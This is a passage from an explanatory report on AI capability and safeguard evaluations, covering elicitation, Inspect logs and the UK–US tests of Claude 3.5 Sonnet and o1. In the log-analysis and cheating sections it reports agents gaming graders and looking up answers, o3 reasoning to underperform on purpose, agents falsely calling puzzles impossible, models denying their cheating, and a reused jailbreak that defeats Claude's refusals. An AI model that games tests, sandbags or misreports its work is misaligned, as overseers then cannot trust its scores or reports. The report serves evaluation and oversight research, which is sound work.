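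Under the checklist, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report experiments that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. UK AISI admits that elicitation is partly a craft and treats the more intuitive advice as "evolving norms". Two competent teams may therefore get different scores from the same model, so readers need to know how much effort each team put into elicitation.

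Evaluators also have to decide which failures to repair. If a tool crashes because of a bug in the test software, the evaluator can reasonably fix it, even during the final test, because an attacker would fix it too. If the model keeps choosing a bad strategy, the evaluator can try to correct this before the final test, but should count any failures that remain, because correcting them during the test would mean partly doing the task for the model.

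Better prompts may not help if a model detects that it is being tested. The Network warns that signs of an evaluation can change a model's behaviour, and that a model may detect them without mentioning them.

The right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. An amateur might type questions into a chatbot, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model and have experts check the results, so one score can't represent both. Techniques that need experts today may also become standard in next year's products, and UK AISI thinks elicitation experiments could help forecast what future models will do with few resources spent on the forecasting.

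### Why the final score needs fresh questions

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best score has partly selected the luckiest prompt. Suppose all 20 are equally good, and with each of them the model has a 50% chance of solving any one of 150 tasks. If the results are independent, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of

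√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.041.

The best of 20 such scores averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the evaluator would report about 58% when the true success rate is 50%.

UK AISI's remedy is to split the test items into three sets that don't overlap. The Network has adopted the split and suggests these sizes:

| Set | What the evaluator does with it | Suggested size | Example with 200 items |
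|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Read the model's answers and try out ideas by hand | 2–5 items | 4 |
| Tuning | Compare prompts, tools and settings | 70–80% | 150 |
| Evaluation | Produce the final score once every choice is fixed | 20–30% | 46 |

The evaluator shouldn't look at the evaluation set during tuning. The Network considers tuning on the same items used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

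If the model solves 23 of the 46 tasks in the evaluation set, its score is 50%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 46) ≈ 0.144,

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be 36% or 64%. The split has removed the bias from choosing a lucky prompt, but the margin is larger than the 8-point exaggeration it prevented. A developer that had promised extra protections for any model above 40% couldn't be confident that this one had crossed the line.

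The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks matters more. With 2,000 tasks, the evaluator could still explore with 4 and tune on 150, and the remaining 1,846 would give a margin of error of only 2.3 percentage points. A set that large is feasible for multiple-choice questions but much harder to produce for realistic hacking exercises, which experts have to build and check.

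The sets must also not overlap in substance. If the 200 tasks include several versions of one exercise, the evaluator may tune the model on one and score it on another. UK AISI's checklist covers this problem, known as data leakage. It also covers the opposite problem, where the tuning tasks differ so much from the final tasks that tuning no longer helps.

### Larger budgets for cyber tasks

UK AISI has found that AI systems succeed more often at cyber tasks when evaluators give them larger budgets, an effect called inference scaling. A budget may limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can process, how long it can reason, or how many attempts it can make. The Network refers evaluators to this UK AISI work.

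The budget matters for the same reason as the number of attempts in red-teaming. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice computer on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. If each attempt costs £5, an evaluator who stops at £50 will probably conclude that the agent can't do the task, while a criminal who spends £500 will probably find that it can.

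Real attempts are rarely independent, since an agent that lacks a crucial piece of knowledge may fail every time. Repeated failures also hurt an attacker more in some settings than in others. Someone who studies a copy of a program at home can fail repeatedly unnoticed, but on a bank's live network the early failures may alert the security team. In biology, a single attempt may take weeks in a laboratory. Evaluators should therefore choose a number of attempts that is realistic for the attacker they have in mind, and preferably report results for several such numbers. If the success rate is still rising at the largest number, the model's limit hasn't been reached.

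### How to judge whether safeguards are good enough

A model that can do something dangerous may still be safe to offer to the public if its safeguards work. UK AISI's February 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, which come with a template for developers, have five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient.
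4. Plan how to assess them after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first step matters most, because nobody can test a claim such as "our model is safe". A developer needs to specify the harm, the people the safeguards must stop, and the assumptions behind the claim. For example, it might claim that a person without specialist training who spends a week trying cannot get detailed help with breaking into a bank's computers. Testers then know whom to imitate and how long to spend. If a team of experts gets past the safeguards after three months, that does not disprove the claim, although the developer may need to make another one about experts.

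The safeguards may include training the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, checks on who can open an account, and staff who look for suspicious use. An evaluation that covers only the refusals could underestimate how well the whole system is protected, or overestimate it if, for example, the developer offers some customers a version without the filters.

Evidence might come from automated tests of the filters, outside red teams and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Each source has limits. An automated test with known attacks gives little information about new ones, and two tests based on the same list of prompts shouldn't count as independent evidence. Red teams are more inventive, but there are usually few testers. Suppose 20 people, each with the skills and time in the developer's claim, all fail to get harmful help. The highest true success rate that is reasonably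 consistent with this result is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

So perhaps one in seven similar people could still succeed. If thousands of attackers tried, that would be a serious weakness, and anyone who succeeded could share the method with the others.

The developer assembles the case, but UK AISI also wants independent experts to examine the evidence. These experts are more likely than the developer's own staff to notice that the testers had too little time, or that the tested system differed from the one on sale. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

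A good test result can soon go out of date. UK AISI lists significant changes to a system as a reason for new tests, such as connecting a model to web search, letting it handle longer inputs or allowing customers to fine-tune it. Another reason is an outside development, such as a new way of getting round safeguards or new software for running agents. A developer should choose these triggers before release, because afterwards it may be tempted to decide that a newly published attack isn't important enough to justify the expense of retesting.

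The principles don't set a universal pass mark for safeguards, so a developer could complete every step by proving an easy claim. The template at least lets readers see how little such a claim covers. For example, a claim about amateurs who try for an hour gives no assurance about anyone more persistent.

### The unfinished US guidelines on misuse

US AISI took a wider view in AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use" means that the same model can serve both useful and harmful ends. NIST released the first draft on 26 July 2024, as part of its work under President Biden's executive order on AI. The draft sets seven objectives for developers:

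1. anticipate how people might misuse a model;
2. plan how to manage the risk;
3. protect the model from theft;
4. measure the risk of misuse;
5. make sure the risk is under control before release;
6. look for misuse after release, and respond to it;
7. be appropriately open about the risk.

Testing is one part of a longer process. Before training a model, a developer can estimate its capabilities from those of similar existing models and decide what level of risk would be unacceptable. After training, the developer measures what the model can do and uses red teams to find out whether attackers could get round its safeguards. Theft is also a concern because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, which makes the results of any safeguard test irrelevant.

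US AISI asked developers to publish information about how they assess and manage misuse risk, and suggested documents to keep for each practice. These documents would help outsiders check whether a developer had followed its own plan, but the guidelines are voluntary, so a developer would face no penalty for keeping poor records.

The second draft, in January 2025, added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk and more advice on cyber, chemical and biological risks. It also covered openly available models and other companies in the supply chain, such as a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model. US AISI put more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Without that comparison, a model could seem dangerous for repeating facts anyone can find in a library.

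President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, a few days after the second draft came out. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 15 March but has not published a final version. Developers can still use the draft, much of which doesn't depend on the order, but they can't treat it as settled US guidance.

### Uplift studies and the new US draft

Testing a model can show that it produces dangerous information, but only an uplift study can show whether people can use that information. Users may misunderstand good advice, fail to notice bad advice, or do just as well without the model.

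NIST's newest draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, may cover more than misuse. NIST describes the American centre's uplift studies as measuring "AI-driven productivity across a range of tasks", and a NIST notice from March 2026 mentions "workforce or productivity uplift". Uplift studies have the same basic design whether the participants are accountants preparing accounts or volunteers posing as fraudsters.

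Two other publications from 2026 offer a standard for judging the draft while it is open for comment. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt methods from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the AI system, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Kelly and colleagues use an established division of validity into four kinds, shown here with the earlier example of 120 volunteers who try to get past a mock version of the bank's identity checks:

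| Kind of validity | Question | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Could chance explain the difference between the groups? | There are too few volunteers |
| Internal | Did the AI system cause the difference? | Some people in the search group secretly use a chatbot |
| Construct | Does the task represent the harm? | The mock checks are easier than the real ones |
| External | Would other people in other settings get similar results? | The volunteers are students, not experienced fraudsters |

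They add a fifth principle, which covers transparency, repeatability and verification.

The uplift in that example was 15 percentage points (40% against 25%). Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.165,

or 16.5 points, so the true uplift could be zero. If the model really raised the success rate from 25% to 40%, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 43% of the time. The bank would need about 150 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%. This matters for safety because a developer could run a small study, find no significant uplift and announce that its model is harmless. The margin of error would show whether the study had ruled out a dangerous effect or was just too small to find one.

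A model's measured uplift depends on the comparison group. Suppose 25% of people succeed at a task with internet search, 38% with an older AI model and 40% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 15 points over search but only 2 over the older model. If the older model will remain available, the 2 points are a fair measure of the marginal risk of releasing the new one. But if ten successive models each add 2 points, the total is 20, even though no single release would have caused alarm. Comparing each model with search as well as its predecessor shows this cumulative increase. NIST also points to a more basic problem, which is that many evaluations lack relevant baselines, such as human performance.

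Novices may gain most from basic explanations, while experts may gain more from help with a difficult step, so a result for one group may not hold for the other. Participants also need practice with the AI system, or the study may measure how quickly they learn to write prompts. Like weak elicitation, this inexperience makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit a serious crime, so they have to use a safe substitute for the task or test its steps separately. Testing separate steps provides more data, because some people will complete a few even if nobody completes the whole task. But a model that helps with four easy steps may not help with the fifth, which could be the one that stops most criminals. Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see the results, because measuring many outcomes, like comparing many models, produces some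 statistically significant differences by chance.

Dropouts can also distort the result. If 15 of the 60 people in the search group give up and the researchers count only those who finished, the group's success rate rises from 25% to 33%, and the uplift falls from 15 points to 7. Researchers can avoid this error by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

Readers of a trial report need to know the exact model and settings, what each group could use, how the researchers recruited and trained participants, how many dropped out, and how markers judged success. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running such trials. The solutions it describes include shared libraries of standard tasks and numbered versions of the test set-up. Both would make it easier to repeat a trial on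 a newer model, which matters because the original model can be out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers studying weapons or hacking may have to keep some tasks secret, but they can still publish the number of participants and the margin of error.

### What the tests can show about real misuse

The different tests are complementary, because someone who wants to misuse a model has to get past its safeguards, obtain useful help and then carry out the plan:

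| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test with strong elicitation | Whether the model can do a dangerous task in test conditions | Whether users could get past the safeguards, or act on the answers |
| Safeguard test | How much skill and effort particular attackers need to get harmful help | Whether the help would make any difference, or whether a new attack would work |
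| Uplift study | Whether particular people do better on a substitute task | What more skilled or persistent people could do with the real task |

A developer can save money by starting with the capability test. If a model fails simple versions of a task despite strong elicitation, a trial with 300 volunteers is probably unnecessary. If it succeeds, an uplift study without safeguards can estimate how much the model would help someone who stole it or got past its protections. A safeguard test then shows how hard those protections are to get past. This order works only if the elicitation is good, since a falsely low score would lead the developer to skip the tests that might have revealed the mistake.

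None of these tests measures how many people will try to misuse a model. After release, developers can get some idea by watching for suspicious requests, as AI 800-1 recommends, but they will miss any misuse they don't recognise. They also can't see requests to copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

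## What does an Inspect log record, and what can others check from it?

When a model fails a hacking exercise, it may have lacked the skill, refused to try, run out of tokens or been given a broken tool. The score doesn't show which of these happened, but an evaluation log often does. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, automatically writes a log for every test.

### How Inspect builds a test

A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset contains the questions, each with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking. The solver is the series of steps that produces an answer. It may just send the question to the model or run an agent with tools. The scorer compares the answer with the target by matching text or using an LLM judge.

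The introductory example in UK AISI's *Inspect* tests whether a model can work out what other people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The solver asks the model to reason step by step, answer, and criticise its own answer. A model then marks the result. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can remove only the self-criticism and see how much it helped.

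UK AISI made Inspect public in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, other government institutions have adopted it, and a companion library offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial. CAISI also runs its evaluations on Inspect, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025).

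### Inside one log

Suppose the bank uses Inspect to ask its chatbot 100 questions about fees. This invented extract shows a small part of the log, in simplified form:

```
status: success
eval:
  created: 2026-11-12 09:14
  task: bank_fees (version 3)
  dataset: fee_questions, 100 samples
  model: supplier/chat-latest
  settings: temperature 0, max_tokens 800
  limits: 12 messages per sample
  revision: commit 4e1c9a7, dirty: true
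results:
  total_samples: 100
  completed_samples: 98
  accuracy: 0.847
sample 41:
  input: What does a same-day transfer cost?
  target: £20
  tool call: search_fees("same-day transfer")
  tool result: "Fees 2025: same-day transfer £25"
  output: A same-day transfer costs £25.
  score: incorrect
  tokens: 2,140 in, 96 out
  error: none
```

The bank could truthfully announce an accuracy of 84.7%, but that score is 83 out of 98 because it leaves out two questions that ended in errors. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 83%. The label "dirty" means the test code included changes or files that nobody had saved in its version history, so a reader who downloads version 4e1c9a7 may not get the code that ran. The model's name is also vague, because "latest" can refer to different models in different months.

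Sample 41 counts as a wrong answer, but the model read its source correctly. The search tool had found last year's fees. The bank needs to update its documents, and a better model would probably have given the same answer.

UK AISI defines the full set of fields in *inspect_ai.log*. A sceptical reader could use them like this:

| Question | Fields to check |
|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Model name, web address of the service, and any switches to a fallback model |
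| Could I repeat the test? | Task version, dataset, settings, code revision and software packages |
| Did every question count? | Run status, completed samples, errors, retries and invalidated samples |
| Did the model have enough time and tokens? | Limits, token counts, and the limit that stopped each sample |
| Was the marking fair? | Target, output, score and the scorer's explanation |
| Did anyone change the settings or scores? | Changes during the run, and later edits with their author and reason |
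| Did the model take a shortcut? | Messages, tool calls and tool results |

A reader with the whole log can also rescore the answers, or export the settings and repeat the run. In *Log Files*, UK AISI warns people to rescore or retry only logs they trust, because both operations run code that the log names.

### What a log can't fix

A log doesn't prove that its publisher is honest because, as UK AISI points out, whoever wrote the log controls every field in it. Inspect's editing function keeps the old score, but someone could alter the file in another way, or run a test ten times and publish only the best log. For many providers, Inspect stores identifiers for individual requests, which the provider could use to confirm that a request took place, but an ordinary reader couldn't.

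Bugs in Inspect can also leave gaps in the log. UK AISI's list of recent fixes includes one for a bug that let an agent's commands run without being recorded in the transcript.

Even an accurate log may not identify the model precisely. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* lists what providers can change behind the same interface, including the model's weights, its hidden instructions and the software that runs it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months and found that one undocumented update had sharply changed a model's performance within a day. A tester can download an open-weight model and keep that exact version, but can't do this with a closed model, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes.

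Testers can at least record which model a name referred to. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports checking that "gemini-flash-latest" meant Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout the study. It also reports that the model's reasoning used up the tokens meant for its answer unless reasoning was switched off. A reader who saw only the cut-off answers might have blamed the model for a problem with the settings.

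When test items are private, outsiders cannot see the questions and targets, so they cannot check whether the answer key is right. A badly chosen test also remains a problem even if the log is perfect.

### Why a pass or fail is not enough

Logs matter most for agents, which may take thousands of steps before they produce a result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a score can mislead. The score may misstate what the agent can do, the ability it measures may not carry over to real work, or a run scored as successful may include dangerous actions.

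The errors can make scores too low or too high. Kirgis and colleagues found that mistakes and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had lowered the rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts by nearly 50%. They also cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. As an example of scores that are too high, they cite a finding that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

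Better test design would prevent some of these errors, but designers can't foresee every shortcut. Results also omit some differences between agents. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators but then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it.

### Seven steps for analysing logs

Staff from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations set out a common method in a joint paper. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise researchers to:

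1. define the purpose of the analysis;
2. organise the logs in a database and deal with incomplete runs;
3. read some transcripts, then search the rest for patterns;
4. turn the general question into a specific one, with signs to look for;
5. build a scanner, a program or language model that finds those signs;
6. compare the scanner's results with human labels;
7. use the results, for example to repair the test or run a statistical analysis.

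Their worked example starts with agents that scored surprisingly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. The researchers ran every puzzle ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used different words. They then gave a language model four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without objecting) and critical refusal (it never tries). While checking the results, they noticed agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was impossible, so they added this behaviour to indirect refusal.

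Ordinary scoring would count all these refusals as lack of skill, so the agents would seem less dangerous than they are.

Dubois and colleagues report that their scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 transcripts. For the simpler question of whether an agent had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. This score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags:

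F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The example's details are slightly inconsistent, however. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner and then gives results for Sonnet 4. It also describes the labelled set as 25% of the data, but the set's 400 transcripts are 32% of the 1,247 in the database. After changing the definition of indirect refusal, the researchers checked the scanner against the same labelled set, so the second check wasn't independent. They list the right size for such a set as an open question.

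High accuracy can also mislead when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 3 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner finds all three but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 13 transcripts, about 10 of them false alarms, so people have to check what the scanner finds.

### How agents cheat in tests

In late 2025, NIST published the results of CAISI's search for cheating in its old transcripts. CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built the task. One form is solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer. Another is grader gaming, where the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

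CAISI found these successful cases:

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Models | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found flags or solutions on the internet | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Looked up newer versions of the code | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Removed checks or wrote code just to pass the tests | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
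| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Bypassed the software flaw they were supposed to exploit | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o | 4.8% |

On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with endless random data. The scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success. The transcript contains the command GPT-4o used, which makes the shortcut obvious.

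The low percentages are averages across models. All five cases in the third row came from o4-mini, so they made up 1% of its 498 tasks. A 1% difference could change its position in a close ranking.

To find these cases, CAISI gave each transcript to three language models, along with examples of cheating and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every successful case. A small random sample would probably have missed such rare cases.

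Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. Every model in CAISI's Cybench results tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

Some of the fault lay with the tests. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its instructions hadn't prohibited looking up Cybench solutions or required models to use the specified flaw in CVE-Bench. It has since rewritten the rules, taken its coding tests offline, and limited internet access in its cyber tests to software packages and approved sites.

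*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers newer models and reports that every one UK AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. These results don't show that cheating has grown since CAISI's search, because UK AISI counted attempts and used different tasks.

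When UK AISI also asked the models about their behaviour, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, so the record of what an agent did is better evidence than its own explanation. But evaluators usually read logs after the event. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which agents targeted real people and organisations. Staff first learned of this from a network alert in July 2026, and scanned the transcripts only afterwards.

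### Signs that a model suspects a test

A transcript may also contain remarks that show the model suspects it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for words such as "scenario" and "roleplay", or for comments about the evaluation's purpose. Their sample scanner returns "yes", "no" or "unsure", and records whether the remark appears only in the model's reasoning. A simple word search would work badly on coding tasks because agents constantly write about testing software.

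Logs can also show how a model could tell it was being tested. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. Evaluators can easily remove such a clue once someone notices it.

In an example that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose. The score alone would have made the model look worse at physics than it was. The absence of such reasoning from a log is much weaker evidence that a model did not underperform on purpose.

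### How far evaluators publish their logs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides an Inspect log viewer for each benchmark run it administers. The viewer shows every exchange with the model, how each answer was scored, and the token counts. Three leaderboards for agents, SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, have also begun to release logs. CAISI and UK AISI published charts and short excerpts for their work on cheating. These explain the behaviour, but readers can't use them to classify all the cases themselves.

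UK AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and knows of no successful cheating in the results. Outsiders can't confirm this without the transcripts.

The best argument for releasing logs is that other people find problems the evaluator didn't know to look for. After users discovered that agents could find future fixes in SWE-bench's code history, they could use the published logs to assess the effect on the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it, so the scores weren't comparable. The benchmark's documentation hadn't made the preferred setting clear.

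Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some logs. The logs may contain commercial secrets or private test questions, and published solutions may end up in the training data of future models. A transcript of a successful cyberattack could also help a criminal. These reasons apply mainly to the individual samples. Inspect can read a log's header, which contains the settings, code version and overall results, without the samples. An evaluator could therefore often publish most of the header even when the questions must stay secret.

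CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least the test configuration and the method of checking for cheating. A subset helps reviewers find a wrong setting that affects every run, but is much less useful for finding rare behaviour. If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a random set of 50 has an 86% chance of containing none. An independent reviewer with confidential access to all the transcripts could look for those cases without putting the questions online.

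## What did the joint UK–US tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 disclose?

When evaluators keep their logs private, outsiders can check only the published report. UK AISI and US AISI published two detailed reports in late 2024, one in November on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December on OpenAI's o1. Earlier that year, the institutes had planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. For these two tests, the developers gave the institutes access to the models before release.

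### Access and time

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a "limited period of access" before its release on 22 October. Their report on o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, uses the same phrase (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes don't disclose how many days or staff either test involved. They mention agreements with leading developers that allow further tests after release, but don't give the terms.

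The early version of o1 lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

In both exercises, staff first ran practice tasks, read the results and fixed faulty prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. They gave the developers their initial findings before release.

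### Who tested what

Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other.

| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks | Findings not published |
| Hacking | The 40 public puzzles in Cybench, ten attempts each | 47 puzzles, 32 of them private, ten attempts each |
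| Software and AI development | Tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent improves a machine-learning model: five attempts each for Claude, ten for o1 | Tasks in software, machine learning and general reasoning that take an expert between a few minutes and 20 hours |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | Harmful requests from the public set HarmBench, with four kinds of attack | HarmBench and two of its own sets, one of them private |

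Both exercises compared the tested model with GPT-4o, o1-preview and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December exercise added the upgraded Claude. The institutes warned readers not to use the results to choose between models. In November they tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, and in both exercises they mostly gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, whatever the cost.

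In most of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The test software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of earlier steps. The software then ran the model's proposed command in an isolated environment and sent back the result. This continued until the agent submitted an answer or reached its limit. The tools included a command line, Python, a file editor and, for hacking, a program for reverse-engineering software.

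The error bars show one standard error, so a 95% margin would be about twice as wide. They mainly reflect how the score might change with a different set of tasks, so they show the uncertainty in what NIST later called generalized accuracy.

### The scores

These scores are out of date, though they are still useful for judging the reports. In 2024, o1 failed every task above the level of a technical non-expert in planning and carrying out cyberattacks. In July 2026, an open-weight Chinese model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

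| Test | Claude, November | o1, December | Claude again, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Cybench, average per attempt | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| UK puzzles for technical non-experts, at least once in ten | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| UK puzzles for security apprentices, at least once in ten | 36% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
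| MLAgentBench (0% is the starting model, 100% the best human result) | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.6% ± 6.1 |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 50% | 67% |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 2% | 2% |

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 puzzles and Claude solved 14. US AISI listed the results for each puzzle and reported that o1 had solved every puzzle that any other model had. The results for o1 and Claude therefore differed on only four puzzles, all solved by o1, which is too few to rule out luck. No model solved a puzzle that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 75 minutes.

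UK AISI also had people help Claude with hacking tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. This is closer to how a criminal would use a model than a fully automated test is. In one task, Claude consistently found two of three security flaws but couldn't exploit the crucial one, even with hints. UK AISI reported no human-assisted tests of o1 and wrote that a lack of time had kept it from assessing the upper limit of the model's abilities.

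US AISI presented its biology scores in charts and described them in words. With Python tools, Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, matched them on reading tables, and did worse on the other three kinds of question. Tools clearly improved its answers on sequences but not on cloning, which involves planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA. o1 came close to the experts on sequences, and matched them on cloning when US AISI took the model's most common answer from 20 attempts.

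US AISI then removed the answer choices from 200 of the sequence questions. o1 and most of the other models did worse, which suggests that the choices had been helping them. Some of o1's errors were tiny, such as answering 380 instead of 379. US AISI had tested research skills, not knowledge of weapons, and said that laboratory uplift studies could better indicate how much a model helps people do the work.

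On software tasks, o1's problems with tools probably lowered its score. In one set of tasks, which required the agent to notice a faulty tool, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. An average that includes this set is a poor measure of how well o1 could program.

### Claude's safeguards

Claude refused nearly all plainly harmful requests, but known attacks got past its refusals. UK AISI reused, unchanged, an attack it had developed against the older version of Claude. The upgraded model complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests in one attempt and 98% within five. Its accuracy on difficult science questions was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it, so the attack probably did not make its answers much worse. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers, and noted that earlier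 research had found the same weakness in other public systems.

US AISI used an LLM judge to score how helpful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% got the lowest score. With each of the four attacks, at least half got a 4 or 5. US AISI published the judge's full instructions and compared its scores with staff scores for 50 answers. The judge and staff agreed exactly on 32 and were within one point on 47. But US AISI had adjusted the judge until it agreed better with staff on those same 50 answers, so agreement on new ones could be lower. Outsiders can't use the judge, a private version of Claude that Anthropic had not trained to refuse.

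### Could an outsider repeat the Cybench result?

Cybench is the best candidate for a repeat because the puzzles are public. For Claude, US AISI and UK AISI disclosed the following:

| What a repeat needs | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Names, categories and human solving times for all 40 | Which puzzles US AISI repaired, and how |
| Model | The exact name of the public version | Whether the version tested before release was identical |
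| Prompts | The kind of information they contained | The wording |
| Tools | A list, the operating system and a 180-second limit on commands | The code and software versions |
| Attempts and limits | Ten attempts of up to 100 messages, with one tool call per message | Nothing important |
| Settings | Temperature 1 (the setting for randomness) and at least 4,096 tokens per step | Nothing important |
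| Scoring | Success if the agent submits the hidden flag | Nothing important |
| Records | Success rate for each puzzle | Transcripts and logs |

A competent outsider could run a similar test and would probably get a similar score, but couldn't explain a difference of a few points. In US AISI's own two runs, for example, the older Claude solved one puzzle in four of ten attempts in November and in all ten in December, while o1-preview went from six to ten. The older Claude's improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The December agents included the adaptations for o1, which may have helped the other models too, but US AISI didn't comment on the difference.

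The change on MLAgentBench was larger and in the opposite direction, with Claude's score falling from 57% to 49%. US AISI had doubled the number of attempts and changed the limits on messages and time. It also reported using nine tasks, but the December results cover eight. The missing task doesn't explain the fall, because leaving it out of the November average would raise that average to 58%.

US AISI and UK AISI also published enough of the underlying numbers for readers to find some small mistakes in the reports. Their report on o1 gives the model's score on apprentice-level puzzles as 46% in one place and 36% in another. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because there were 13 such puzzles and six successes would be 46%, while no whole number of successes gives 36%. The report also prints an average of 34.5% below o1's per-puzzle results on Cybench, but those results average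 35.5%.

Outsiders can't repeat UK AISI's hacking test in full because most of its puzzles are private. UK AISI described a few of them and published one sample prompt, which simply gives the agent the flag's location and an instruction to find it.

### Later reports from the same institutes

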